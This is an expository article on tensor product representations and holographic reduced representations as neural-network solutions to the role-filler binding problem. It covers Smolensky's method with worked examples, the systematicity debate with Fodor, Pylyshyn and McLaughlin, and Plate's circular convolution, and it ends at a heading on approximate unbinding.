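# Tensor product representations and vector symbolic architectures as models of role-filler binding

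## The binding problem and the challenge of 1988

A tensor product representation encodes a structured object, such as a sentence, a list or a fraction, as a single array of numbers. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky developed the method between 1987 and 1990 for neural networks, which compute by passing numbers between many simple units. Vector symbolic architectures, among them the holographic reduced representations that Tony Plate introduced in 1991, also encode structured objects as arrays, but keep the array the same length however large the object is. Both approaches treat a structure as a set of filled positions, and use some form of multiplication to combine the code for each position with the code for its occupant. Their inventors intended them as designs for networks. More recently, researchers have asked whether ordinary networks, including large language models, learn such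 codes through training alone.

### Roles and fillers

A three-word sentence shows why a network must bind words to roles. A network can represent a word as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Let "cats" be [1, 0], "chase" [2, 1] and "dogs" [0, 3]. The simplest code for a sentence is the sum of its word vectors, entry by entry, so "cats chase dogs" is [3, 4]. But "dogs chase cats" is also [3, 4], because addition ignores order, and no later computation on the sum can recover who is chasing whom. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, list similar cases from other fields: 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then P", and a computer function with its two arguments swapped.

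The missing information is which word goes with which position. The words are called fillers, and the positions (subject, verb, object) are called roles. Binding means combining a filler with a role so that the result records that they belong together. The two sentences have the same fillers and roles but pair them differently, with "cats" as the subject in one and the object in the other. Roles need not be grammatical. In the fraction 3/7 they are numerator and denominator, and *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) treats the sequence 2, 1, 7 as the pairs 2 with first, 1 with second and 7 with third.

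The binding problem is how a network can represent which pieces of information belong together. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, trace the name to neuroscience, where it covers questions such as how the brain joins the colour and shape of one object, or picks a single voice out of a crowd. In their example, a network has separate features for colours and shapes. A red apple next to a green pear turns on red, green, apple and pear, and so does a green apple next to a red pear. This confusion is called the superposition catastrophe, and Greff and colleagues credit Frank Rosenblatt with describing a simple form of it in 1961. Christoph von der Malsburg proposed one solution in 1981, in which neurons that stand for features of the same object fire in synchrony and neurons for different objects fire at different moments.

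### One code for every pair

Connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, had a more ordinary solution, which was to give every pair of filler and role its own unit. One unit is active when "cats" is the subject, and a different one when "cats" is the object. Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, calls this a purely local representation and gives the number of units it needs as the number of elements times the number of positions. Eighty nouns that can each occur in ten positions therefore need 800 units, and a structure that fills all ten positions activates only ten of them.

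Besides needing many units, such a network can represent only a fixed number of positions. If it was built for ten, it has no units for an eleventh. It also ignores similarity between nouns, so the codes for "cats" and "kittens" in the same position differ as much as those for "cats" and "trombones". Some modellers reduced this second problem by giving each position a pool of units and representing the noun as a pattern of activity over the pool, so that similar nouns in the same position get similar patterns. But the number of positions is still fixed, and, as Smolensky points out, similar elements still have similar codes only when they occupy exactly the same role.

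Atomic pair coding gives each pair its own vector instead of its own unit. Since many vectors can share the same units, the network no longer needs 800 units. But it still needs 800 unrelated vectors, and whatever it has learned about "cats" as subject is of no use for "cats" as object. A scheme that assembled the pair codes from parts would need only 80 noun vectors, 10 position vectors and a rule for combining them. McCoy and colleagues consider atomic pairs an unlikely strategy for large language models because the models would have to learn so many codes. This argument is weak on its own for systems with billions of parameters; their experiments on role-filler pairs withheld from the analysis address the question more directly.

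### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In 1988 the objection to codes without parts became the centre of a general attack on connectionism by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. They thought that neural networks could explain much less than the enthusiasm for them suggested. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* defended what they called the Classical view, on which thinking is the manipulation of symbols. On this view, mental representations have parts with meanings of their own, and mental processes are sensitive to how those parts fit together.

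Fodor and Pylyshyn explain the difference between Classical and connectionist representations with two toy machines that infer A from "A and B". The Classical machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. The expression "A and B" literally contains the expression "A". The connectionist machine has a node labeled "A and B", and activity in this node excites another node labeled "A". Only the label has parts, and the machine would run exactly as before if someone erased or exchanged the labels. In their view, spreading a node over a large population of units does not help, because the individual units are physical parts that do not stand for A or for B.

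Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument starts from the fact that any English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned the language by memorising an enormous phrase book might well understand only one of them, since one can memorise any entry without the others. They call the absence of such gaps systematicity, and they hold that thought has it too, so whoever can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. The Classical view predicts this because the two thoughts consist of the same parts under the same rules of combination, so a mind that can build one can build the other. If each thought is an unanalysed node, nothing connects the two, and minds that can think only one of them should be common.

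The same reasoning applies to inference. A network could infer P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q", since it represents these as two separate nodes with separate connections. Fodor and Pylyshyn could also have used an older argument from productivity, the claim that people can in principle think an unlimited number of thoughts. They set it aside because connectionists could reject that idealisation, whereas the argument from systematicity does not depend on it. The premise that thought is systematic is hard to dispute for human language but less secure for animals, which they also include. They describe a creature that can learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle but can never learn the reverse, and say that they are "prepared to bet" against finding many like it, but they cite no experiments on the point.

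Fodor and Pylyshyn treat atomic pair coding separately. They found the idea in work by Geoffrey Hinton and others, and their example is a belief made up of the features John-subject, loves and Mary-object. Mary-object has nothing in common with Mary-subject except the spelling of the label, so the coding does not explain systematicity. It also cannot distinguish "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" from "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", because both have the features John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates and Sally-patient. Finer features, such as being the agent of a loving of Mary, could separate the two, but then the number of primitive features would approach the number of sentences in the language. They cite an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the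 universe.

This last objection also applies to schemes that build their codes from shared parts, such as a vector for John and a vector for "agent". These schemes will still confuse the two beliefs if the role specifies only "agent", because that leaves open which verb John is the agent of. Besides shared parts, a scheme needs either roles specific enough for the structure being represented or a way to use one structure as a filler inside another.

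Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipated that a connectionist might simply stipulate that every network with a node for "a loves b" also has one for "b loves a". They replied that this explains nothing without a mechanism to enforce it, and that the only known mechanism is a Classical symbol system. They did not object to building such a system out of network units, but held that the network would then describe how the brain carries out symbol processing and leave the psychological theory unchanged. *Systematicity redux* later put the argument as a dilemma: connectionism either fails to explain systematicity, and is inadequate, or explains it by implementing a language of thought, and is not an alternative to the Classical view.

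### What connectionists could answer

The connectionists had good reasons to want a third possibility. Their networks learned from examples, and when damaged or overloaded they tended to get worse gradually, where a conventional program would crash. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, the best-known advocates of the approach, had trained a network that produced both regular and irregular English past tenses through a single process. They also doubted that unlimited recursion was essential to human thinking, because people cope so badly with sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that memory limits explain such failures, and that people have no difficulty with "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", which is also recursive.

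Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, set out the most developed version of the position. He placed connectionist models at a level between symbolic models and models of neurons. The numbers in such a model correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use, so a description in terms of whole concepts is only roughly true. In one of his examples, the representation of coffee extracted from "can with coffee" differs from the one extracted from "man with coffee". Fodor and Pylyshyn countered with the inference that if turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris. They asked why the conclusion is guaranteed if "slower than" means something slightly different in each premise. Smolensky had no worked-out answer in the passages they quote. But the example shows only that some representations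 must stay the same across some contexts, not that all of them always do.

A more direct reply was to deny that networks lacked structure. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed to numerous attempts by connectionists to represent structure, and concluded that this could not be the main point of disagreement. They were right that such attempts existed. Smolensky had already proposed tensor product representations when Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that nobody had indicated how a network might get the force of structured symbols. But showing that networks can hold structured codes met only half of the challenge, which was also to explain why minds are systematic as a rule. A network that can hold such codes might still learn something else. In 2020, Greff and colleagues still described the failure of neural networks to generalise systematically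 as persistent, and blamed it on the binding problem.

The force of the charge of mere implementation depends on how closely the network matches the symbol system. McCoy and colleagues distinguish three positions. Eliminativists expect network theories to replace symbols altogether, while implementationalists hold that a successful network must contain a symbol system. Smolensky's limitivism holds that networks approach symbol systems in the limit but realise them only approximately in practice. If he is right, the symbolic account alone will get some of the behaviour wrong, and a theory must also explain the departures from it. Fodor and Pylyshyn supplied a useful test for all sides by requiring that a representation's structure cause the system's behaviour, not merely be something an observer can read into the numbers.

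### Operations on vectors, and the networks that hold them

Whether a network can represent structures with parts without being wired as a symbol machine depends on what one can do with vectors. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so for [1, 2] and [3, 4] it is 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. Two vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles, when their dot product is zero, as with [1, 0] and [0, 1]. The outer product multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other and keeps all the results in a grid. For [1, 2] and [3, 4], the grid has the rows [3, 4] and [6, 8]. Vectors of lengths m and n produce a grid of m × n numbers.

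A set of vectors is linearly independent if no member is a weighted sum of the others. The vectors [1, 0] and [1, 1] are independent, although they are not orthogonal. Adding [0, 1] makes the set dependent, because [1, 0] + [0, 1] = [1, 1]. A linearly independent set of vectors with n entries each has at most n members.

The later experiments use two main kinds of network. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and updates a vector, its hidden state, after each item. Researchers often join two such networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the whole input and passes its final hidden state to the decoder, which produces the output from that vector. McCoy and colleagues give the example of a pair trained to turn the letters Q, M, Z into Z, M, Q. The decoder does not receive the letters, so when it produces them in the right order, the vector must contain both the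 letters and their positions in some form.

A transformer, the design behind current language models, keeps many vectors at once. It divides text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in a series of layers, each producing a new vector for every token. McCoy and colleagues count 25 layers in GPT-OSS, an open language model from OpenAI. If each word of "The spy helped the poet" is one token, the model computes 125 vectors for the five words, and any of them may hold information about earlier words.

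To find out what such a vector contains, researchers often use a linear probe. They collect vectors from a trained network and label each with a fact about the input, such as whether "cats" is the subject. They then fit weights whose dot product with a vector predicts its label. With the weights [1, −1] and a threshold of zero, the vector [3, 1] scores 2, meaning yes, and [1, 4] scores −3, meaning no. If the probe also works on new sentences, the fact is present in the vectors in an easily readable form. But the probe can work equally well whether "cats as subject" has its own unrelated vector or a code built from one vector for "cats" and another for "subject".

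## Smolensky's tensor product binding, 1987-1990

Smolensky proposed a rule for building the code for "cats as subject" from one vector for "cats" and another for "subject". He outlined it at a conference in 1987 and gave the definitions and proofs in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), where he said that the work had begun as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn's attack. Since he was already presenting it in 1987, he must have known their argument before they published it.

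### Binding and superposition

The modeller first chooses roles and fillers for the structures. Smolensky calls this choice a role decomposition, and it turns each structure into an unordered set of filler-role pairs. For strings of letters, the obvious roles are positions, so the string aba becomes a in first position, b in second and a in third. The set does not need to be ordered because the roles specify the order of the letters.

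The role of a letter can also be its pair of neighbours instead of its position, so that aba becomes a between the start and b, b between a and a, and a between b and the end. This choice has a flaw, since aaa and aaaa yield the same set of pairs. But neighbours can work better than positions when a network must hold two strings at once. With positional roles, ab and cd together give the same four pairs as ad and cb. If the role of a letter is its right-hand neighbour, ab and cd give "a before b" and "c before d", while ad and cb give "a before d" and "c before b". Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network used neighbours as roles, which suited its task because the ending of an English past tense depends on the sound before it ("buzz" adds a d sound, "bus" a t sound), wherever in the word that sound falls.

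Each filler and each role then gets a vector. To bind a filler to a role, one takes the outer product of their vectors, and to represent the whole structure, one adds the products:

T = Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

Here fᵢ is the vector for the filler of role i, rᵢ is the vector for the role, and ⊗ is the outer product. The tensor product generalizes the outer product to more than two vectors, giving arrays with three or more dimensions. In a network, T is a grid of binding units, one for each pair of a filler unit and a role unit, and each binding unit's activity is the product of the activities of its pair. If the filler unit marks a feature of words and the role unit marks a feature of positions, the binding unit detects the two features together.

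For example, to represent "cats chase dogs" without the verb, let "cats" be [1, 2], "dogs" [3, −1], subject [1, 0] and object [1, 1]. Binding "cats" to subject gives a matrix with the rows [1, 0] and [2, 0]. Binding "dogs" to object gives the rows [3, 3] and [−1, −1]. The sum of the two matrices represents the sentence and has the rows [4, 3] and [1, −1].

For "dogs chase cats", the first binding has the rows [3, 0] and [−1, 0], and the second has the rows [1, 1] and [2, 2]. Their sum has the rows [4, 1] and [1, 2]. The two sentences now have different codes, although both come from the same four vectors.

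### Local codes as special cases

Smolensky showed that nearly all earlier connectionist codes for structures were tensor products with especially simple vectors. In a purely local code, every filler and role vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, for example "cats" [1, 0], "dogs" [0, 1], subject [1, 0] and object [0, 1]. "Cats chase dogs" then has the rows [1, 0] and [0, 1], and each entry is a unit reserved for one filler-role pair. NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English, used a local code for its input, with seven letter positions and a separate unit for each letter in each position.

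If only the roles have this simple form, each role gets its own column. With "cats" as [1, 2] and "dogs" as [3, −1], the first column of the matrix is [1, 2] and the second is [3, −1]. This is the scheme with a pool of units for each position, which Smolensky calls semi-local. In the fully distributed case, both fillers and roles are patterns over many units, and all bindings share the same binding units.

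In the general case, roles can be similar to one another. Smolensky illustrates this with a speech signal, in which the roles are moments in time and the fillers are energy levels. Each moment is represented by a peaked pattern over five role units, so the patterns for neighbouring moments overlap, and the pattern for moment 4.2 is close to the one for moment 4. A network can then apply what it learns about one moment to the next. The set of roles can also be infinite, because even a five-dimensional space contains infinitely many vectors.

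How much this matters depends on the rest of the network. If every unit computes only a weighted sum of its inputs, a change of coordinates converts a local code into a distributed one, and Smolensky notes that the two networks will behave the same way, with a few qualifications. They will respond differently to damage, and the usual learning rules will produce different results in them. The equivalence fails completely if the units are nonlinear.

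### Unbinding

To recover a filler, one multiplies the matrix by a suitable vector u, which means taking the dot product of u with each row. Since T is a sum of products, the result is a weighted sum of the fillers:

T u = Σ fᵢ (rᵢ · u)

The weight on each filler is the dot product of its role vector with u. Recovering one filler exactly therefore requires a u whose dot product is 1 with that filler's role vector and 0 with every other role vector.

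If the role vectors are orthonormal (orthogonal and of length 1), multiplying the matrix by a role vector retrieves its filler. Take subject as [0.6, 0.8] and object as [−0.8, 0.6]. The matrix for "Cats chase dogs" then has the rows [−1.8, 2.6] and [2, 1]. Multiplying it by the subject vector gives [1, 2], which is "cats", even though every entry of the matrix mixes the two words.

The roles in the original example, [1, 0] and [1, 1], are not orthogonal, but their fillers can still be recovered exactly because the roles are linearly independent. Any linearly independent roles rᵢ have unbinding vectors uⱼ such that rᵢ · uⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. In *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations*, Smolensky, Lee and colleagues (2016) find these vectors by writing the role vectors as the columns of a matrix and taking the rows of its inverse. For subject and object, this gives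 [1, −1] and [0, 1]. Multiplying the matrix for "cats chase dogs" by [1, −1] gives [4 − 3, 1 + 1] = [1, 2], the vector for "cats", and multiplying it by [0, 1] gives [3, −1], the vector for "dogs".

A network may not have the unbinding vectors, which someone must calculate or the network must learn. The role vectors themselves are always at hand, and Smolensky calls their use for retrieval "self-addressing". With roles that are not orthogonal, it produces crosstalk:

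| Multiply by | "Cats chase dogs" | "Dogs chase cats" |
|---|---|---|
| Unbinding vector for subject, [1, −1] | [1, 2] = cats | [3, −1] = dogs |
| Unbinding vector for object, [0, 1] | [3, −1] = dogs | [1, 2] = cats |
| Subject vector itself, [1, 0] | [4, 1] = cats + dogs | [4, 1] = dogs + cats |
| Object vector itself, [1, 1] | [7, 0] = cats + 2 × dogs | [5, 3] = dogs + 2 × cats |

The subject vector returns [4, 1] for both sentences, so a network cannot use it to determine who is chasing whom. The object vector works better because it gives the correct word twice the weight of the wrong one. In general, the weight of a wrong filler j relative to the correct filler i is (rⱼ · rᵢ) / (rᵢ · rᵢ). Smolensky calls this ratio the intrusion of role j into role i, and it grows as the roles become more alike. Similar role vectors therefore help a network generalise from one position to another, but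 also make it easier to confuse what the positions contain.

If the roles are linearly dependent, no choice of u can recover every filler. Suppose the example also has a verb role, [0, 1]. The object vector [1, 1] is now the sum of the subject and verb vectors, so any u that has a dot product of 1 with subject and 0 with verb also has a dot product of 1 with object. Such a u returns the sum of the vectors for "cats" and "dogs" rather than "cats" alone. The matrix is also too small, since it has four entries and three words of two entries each need six.

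Because the tensor product treats its two vectors alike, one can also start with a filler and find its role. The vector [1/7, 3/7] has a dot product of 1 with "cats" and 0 with "dogs". Multiplying the rows of the matrix for "cats chase dogs" by 1/7 and 3/7 and adding them gives [1, 0], the subject vector. But a word can fill several roles, and for "cats chase cats" the same calculation gives [2, 1], the sum of the subject and object vectors.

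### Graceful saturation

Unlike a network with a separate pool of units for each position, a fully distributed tensor product always has room for another binding, though adding one increases crosstalk. Smolensky calls this graceful saturation and gives two conditions for it. A change in any one filler must change the code, however many bindings the code contains. The code must also saturate, meaning that beyond some number of bindings, different structures begin to share codes.

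Smolensky calculated how quickly crosstalk grows with random role vectors of length 1 and N entries. The dot product of two such vectors has an expected absolute value of √(2/(π(N − 1))), or about 0.08 for N = 100. In a structure with n bindings, each of the other n − 1 fillers adds crosstalk of this size on average. The total reaches 1, the weight of the correct filler, when n = 1 + √(π(N − 1)/2). This is about 13 bindings for N = 100 and 26 for N = 400, so quadrupling the number of role units roughly doubles the number of bindings needed to reach that level.

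Smolensky describes this estimate as very conservative, because it adds the intrusions as if they all had the same sign. In any one entry of the recovered vector, some raise the value and others lower it. If the fillers are unrelated and equally long, the typical error relative to the correct filler is about √((n − 1)/N). With N = 100, thirteen bindings then leave an error about a third as large as the filler, and the error equals the filler in size only at about 100 bindings. A network with the exact unbinding vectors could recover up to 100 fillers without error, since at most 100 vectors with 100 entries can be linearly independent.

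Some sets of role vectors also work better than random ones. Smolensky defined an optimal set as one that minimises the squared difference between the original and recovered fillers, and described a procedure by which a network could learn such a set.

### Tensor products inside a network

In Smolensky's design, a network can compute the products using junctions that multiply. Each junction takes the activities of a filler unit and a role unit and passes their product to a binding unit. For unbinding, the same junctions take activity from the binding and role units and pass the products to the filler units. One set of filler and role units produces one binding at a time, and the binding units accumulate the results. With several sets, the network can produce several bindings at once.

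The number of bindings a network can produce at once is therefore separate from the number it can hold. Smolensky thought human vision had the same property. People see a scene with a huge number of features in their proper places, but in any period of about 50 milliseconds they can bind the features of only a small region. In models with a dedicated pool for each position, the two numbers tend to be the same.

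Accumulating products in this way is formally identical to Hebbian learning, which strengthens the connection between two units in proportion to the product of their activities. One can therefore also regard T as the connections of a memory that takes in a role and returns a filler. Such memories suffer from crosstalk unless their inputs are orthogonal.

Superposition also limits what an output unit can compute as a weighted sum of the code. Consider the two-letter strings ax, by, ay and bx. The codes for ax and by add up to the same total as the codes for ay and bx, because both totals contain a and b in first position and x and y in second. The unit's responses to ax and by must therefore add up to the same number as its responses to ay and bx, so it cannot give 1 for ax and by and 0 for ay and bx. This holds for any code that adds separate bindings of letters to positions, whatever vectors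 it uses. Roles based on the right-hand neighbour would avoid the problem here, because "a before x" and "a before y" are different bindings. Smolensky expected that memories for structures would often need additional units to detect combinations of bindings.

Charles Dolan and Smolensky showed that the design worked in practice, within these limits, by building the Tensor Product Production System, a network that applied if-then rules to symbolic structures. It matched the rules' conditions, bound variables to values and substituted those values into the rules' actions.

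### Structures inside structures

Addition also creates ambiguity when a network must represent two clauses at once. The matrices for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" add up to a matrix with rows [8, 4] and [2, 1]. The matrices for "cats chase cats" and "dogs chase dogs" have the same sum, because in both pairs each animal is the subject once and the object once. Fodor and Pylyshyn had described this confusion using John, Mary, Bill and Sally.

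The tensor product can keep the two clauses distinct, because a whole matrix can be a filler. Let "first clause" be the role [1, 0] and "second clause" the role [1, 1]. Binding a clause to its role multiplies the clause's matrix by each entry of the role vector, which gives two matrices, or eight numbers. For "cats chase dogs, and dogs chase cats", the first matrix is the sum of both clauses, with the rows [8, 4] and [2, 1]. The second is "dogs chase cats" alone, with the rows [4, 1] and [1, 2]. Unbinding the first clause with [1, −1] subtracts the second matrix from the first and leaves [4, 3] and [1, −1], the code for "cats chase dogs". A second unbinding then recovers the words. The other pair of clauses, "cats chase cats, and dogs chase dogs", would have a different second matrix.

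Smolensky applied tensor product binding to binary trees, in which every node is either a symbol or a pair of smaller trees. A symbol's role is its path from the root, such as "left branch of the right branch", and the vector for this role can be the tensor product of a vector for "left" and a vector for "right". He proved that fixed linear operations on the vectors can extract the left or right part of a tree and join two trees into one. A single weight matrix can thus extract the left part of every tree, including trees with new arrangements of symbols. This comes close to the sensitivity to structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn had demanded.

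Tensor product representations grow exponentially with the depth of the structure. If a lone symbol is at depth 1, a word in a clause is at depth 2, and a word in a clause within a larger structure is at depth 3. The code for a symbol at depth k is a product of k vectors, so if each vector has d entries, the code has d^k. With d = 10, this means 100 numbers at depth 2, 1,000 at depth 3 and a million at depth 6. Arrays of different shapes cannot be added, so a structure with symbols at several depths needs an array for each depth. The system that Smolensky and colleagues built to answer questions about short stories represents a fact such as "the apple is in the kitchen at time 3" as a product of four vectors, for the relation, the apple, the kitchen and the time. With vectors of 100 entries, such a knowledge base would need 100 million numbers, however few facts it contained.

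Shorter role vectors slow the growth. A binary tree has only two basic roles, left and right, so each role vector needs only two entries. A symbol with 100 entries at depth 6 then takes 100 × 2⁵ = 3,200 numbers. A full binary tree has 32 symbols at that depth, and storing them in separate 100-unit registers would take the same space. Exact recovery of arbitrary fillers can never take less space than separate registers, because the code must contain at least as many numbers as the fillers do together. Even for a sparse tree, the tensor product reserves space for all 32 positions.

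Smolensky listed this "potentially prohibitive growth" in the number of binding units as a problem he had not solved, and suggested discarding some of the units. Earlier models had in effect done so. David Touretzky and Geoffrey Hinton's code for triples of letters corresponds to a product of three N-entry vectors that keeps only N of the N³ units, those on the main diagonal. Plate's holographic reduced representations, which keep every structure at one fixed length, became the best-known alternative.

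### Fodor and McLaughlin's objection

Fodor did not think any of this answered the 1988 challenge. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990), he and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued that a tensor product does not really have constituents. They held that a Classical constituent must be present whenever the complex expression is, as the word "Jack" is on the page whenever someone writes "Jack loves Jill". A tensor product does not meet this condition. In the example with the roles [0.6, 0.8] and [−0.8, 0.6], neither "cats" [1, 2] nor "dogs" [3, −1] appears as a row or column of the matrix. With the roles [1, 0] and [1, 1], "dogs" does appear as the second column, but only because the subject role vector happens to have a zero in its second position.

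They concluded from this that the constituents of a tensor product cannot cause anything. In their view, what the network does next depends only on the activities of the binding units, because the vectors for "cats" and "subject" do not exist in the network. Without causally effective constituents, the network could not be sensitive to structure in the way needed to explain systematicity. If Smolensky did provide such constituents, he would merely have implemented a Classical system.

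Smolensky's eventual reply was sixty-seven pages long, according to McLaughlin (1997) in *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture*. The reply depends on separating what causes a network's behaviour from what explains it. The causes are the activities of individual units and the connections between them, and there are no symbols at that level. But the activities as a whole have the form Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ, and this form explains why the network treats related sentences in related ways. Smolensky had already written in the 1990 paper that extracting part of a tree would be a mathematical relation between two patterns, not a step that the network carries out. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, summarised the view as the claim that vectors encode Classical trees, and maintained that it still did not work.

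The claim that the constituents cannot be causes was the weakest part of the objection. Aydede, in *Language of Thought*, observes that Fodor and McLaughlin treated it as obvious and hardly argued for it. The running example also gives a reason to doubt it. If a further unit is connected to the four binding units with the weights 1/7, −1/7, 3/7 and −3/7, reading the matrix row by row, its activity is 1 for "cats chase dogs" and 0 for "dogs chase cats". Subtracting the binding of "cats" and subject from the matrix and adding the binding of "dogs" and subject lowers the activity from 1 to 0. The binding therefore causes the response, in the ordinary sense that a cause makes a difference, although the vector for "cats" is nowhere in the matrix. The example proves only that bindings can have effects in a network with suitable connections. Whether they do in a particular trained network is an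 empirical question, which researchers have since tested by editing bindings in language models.

Fodor and McLaughlin also pointed out that there are many ways to split a vector into parts. The matrix with the rows [4, 3] and [1, −1] is "cats" as subject plus "dogs" as object, but it is equally [4, 1] bound to [1, 0] plus [3, −1] bound to [0, 1]. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, answered that Classical machines have the same problem. A machine could divide the string "Jack loves Jill" into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill", and a Classical machine gets the words right because its designers built it to recognise spaces. Likewise, a network with the right unbinding vectors gets the right fillers. This is a fair answer for a designed network, but the problem remains in practice for a trained one, because the researcher does not know in advance which roles and fillers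 to look for.

Fodor and McLaughlin's remaining argument concerned systematicity. They granted that Smolensky could wire a network to represent "a loves b" if and only if it represents "b loves a", but argued that he could equally wire one to represent "a loves b" if and only if it represents some unrelated sentence. In a Classical system, they held, the connection between related thoughts is part of the architecture. Guarini replied that "connectionist architecture" is too loose a term for this comparison. Networks in general need not be systematic, but one that can bind any available filler to any available role can represent Jill loving Jack as soon as it can represent Jack loving Jill.

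Guarini's reply puts tensor product networks on an equal footing with Classical systems. Each architecture guarantees systematicity once it is in place, but neither explains why a brain, or a network that learns from examples, should have that architecture rather than another. Hadley, a computer scientist at Simon Fraser University, rejected the principle behind Fodor and McLaughlin's argument that systematicity must follow from the architecture as a matter of natural law. He doubted that any existing connectionist system would do better than Smolensky's if their analysis were correct.

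Aydede thought both sides had misunderstood the issue. In his view, a language of thought needs representations that combine in a regular way and processes that respond to how they are combined. He considered it a detail of implementation whether the parts of a representation are literally present in it, like words on a page. If tensor product networks could do everything their defenders hoped, which Aydede left open, they would be a new kind of language of thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion would then hold, but not in the way they had argued for it, because the symbols would no longer be separate objects that a machine moves around.

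### Learned representations

Some connectionists had a different reason to find Smolensky's work unnecessary. They argued that children learn to represent sentences without being told how, so a network with the right learning rule should also find suitable representations without theorists designing them. Smolensky replied that the learning rules and simulators of 1990 did not seem powerful enough to learn representations of language. Even if such learning became feasible, he added, researchers would still have to explain how the learned representations worked, and he expected this to require the kind of analysis he had begun. Observation alone had not been enough to understand real neural networks, or even artificial ones whose computations were far simpler than most language processing. Smolensky's paper analysed codes whose roles and fillers the modeller had chosen, and left open how to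 find the roles in a network that had learned its own code.

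## Plate's holographic reduced representations, 1991-1995

Smolensky had not solved the problem that tensor product codes grow with every level of nesting. The array for "Mark ate the fish" is larger than the array for "Mark", so the clause does not fit where a single word would in "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish". In 1991, Tony Plate proposed a way to bind two vectors into a third of the same length in *Holographic Reduced Representations*. The vector for a clause is then as long as the vector for a word, so a clause can itself be a filler.

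### Reduced descriptions

Plate took the aim from Geoffrey Hinton, his colleague at the University of Toronto. In *Representing part-whole hierarchies in connectionist networks* (1988), Hinton discussed the sentence "Bill was annoyed that John disliked Mary". The clause "John disliked Mary" has a lot in common with the whole sentence, and understanding it takes the same kind of knowledge. Similarly, a room may contain a picture of another room, which may be as complicated as the real one. But a network with separate units for every part has fewer and fewer units for the parts further down. Hinton therefore wanted a network to use all its main units for whatever it was attending to, and to represent the same thing by a more compact pattern, which he called a reduced description, when it was only part of something else.

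A reduced description is similar to the address of a record in a conventional computer, since both are short codes that lead to longer ones. But an address normally contains no information about the record, whereas a reduced description should contain enough useful information about what it represents that the network only occasionally has to retrieve the full version. Hinton sketched the extra units that might convert one version into the other, but Plate pointed out that he gave no concrete method for computing the reduced description.

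Other researchers had found ways to limit the growth. Bennet Murdock and Janet Metcalfe modelled human memory with ordinary convolution, which combines two vectors of length n into one of length 2n − 1. Convolving the result with a third vector gives length 3n − 2. Metcalfe discarded the outer entries, while Murdock allowed vectors of infinite length. Jordan Pollack trained a network to compress structures into vectors of fixed length and expand them again. Plate's method required no training, and in a longer article also called *Holographic Reduced Representations*, Plate (1995) objected that Pollack's training was slow and that its success with new structures varied greatly.

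### Circular convolution

Plate's binding operation is circular convolution, written ⊛, which was already standard in signal processing. For vectors x and y with n entries, numbered from 0, entry j of z = x ⊛ y is

z_j = Σ_k x_k y_(j−k mod n)

Here k runs from 0 to n − 1, and "mod n" means that an index below 0 wraps around to the end, so that −1 becomes n − 1. For x = (1, 2, 3) and y = (0, 1, 2), the three entries are:

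- z₀ = 1 × 0 + 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7
- z₁ = 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 3 × 2 = 7
- z₂ = 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 4

The result is (7, 7, 4). The same nine products make up the outer product of x and y, which has the rows [0, 1, 2], [0, 2, 4] and [0, 3, 6]. Circular convolution adds them along diagonals that run from top right to bottom left and wrap around the edge of the grid. The diagonal through the top left corner contains 0, 4 and 3, which add up to 7. The second contains 1, 0 and 6, which also add up to 7, and the third contains 2, 2 and 0, which add up to 4.

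A holographic reduced representation (HRR) is a compressed tensor product representation. The compression consists only of additions, so compressing each outer product and then adding the results gives the same vector as adding the outer products and then compressing the total. Smolensky had suggested saving space by discarding some of the binding units, whereas Plate's method uses all of them but stores only sums of n units each. The name refers to holography because convolution-based memory is closely related to how a hologram stores an image.

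Computing a convolution directly from the definition takes n² multiplications. A faster method uses the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites a vector as a mixture of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). To convolve two vectors, one transforms both, multiplies their amplitudes and adds their phases at each frequency, and transforms the result back. At frequency zero, for example, the transform is the sum of the entries, which is 6 for (1, 2, 3) and 3 for (0, 1, 2). Their product, 18, equals the sum of the entries of the convolution, (7, 7, 4). With the fast Fourier transform, the whole calculation takes time proportional to n log n. For n = 1,024, n² is about a million, while n log₂ n is about ten thousand. According to Plate, the fast method becomes quicker at about 32 entries.

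### Approximate unbinding and clean-up

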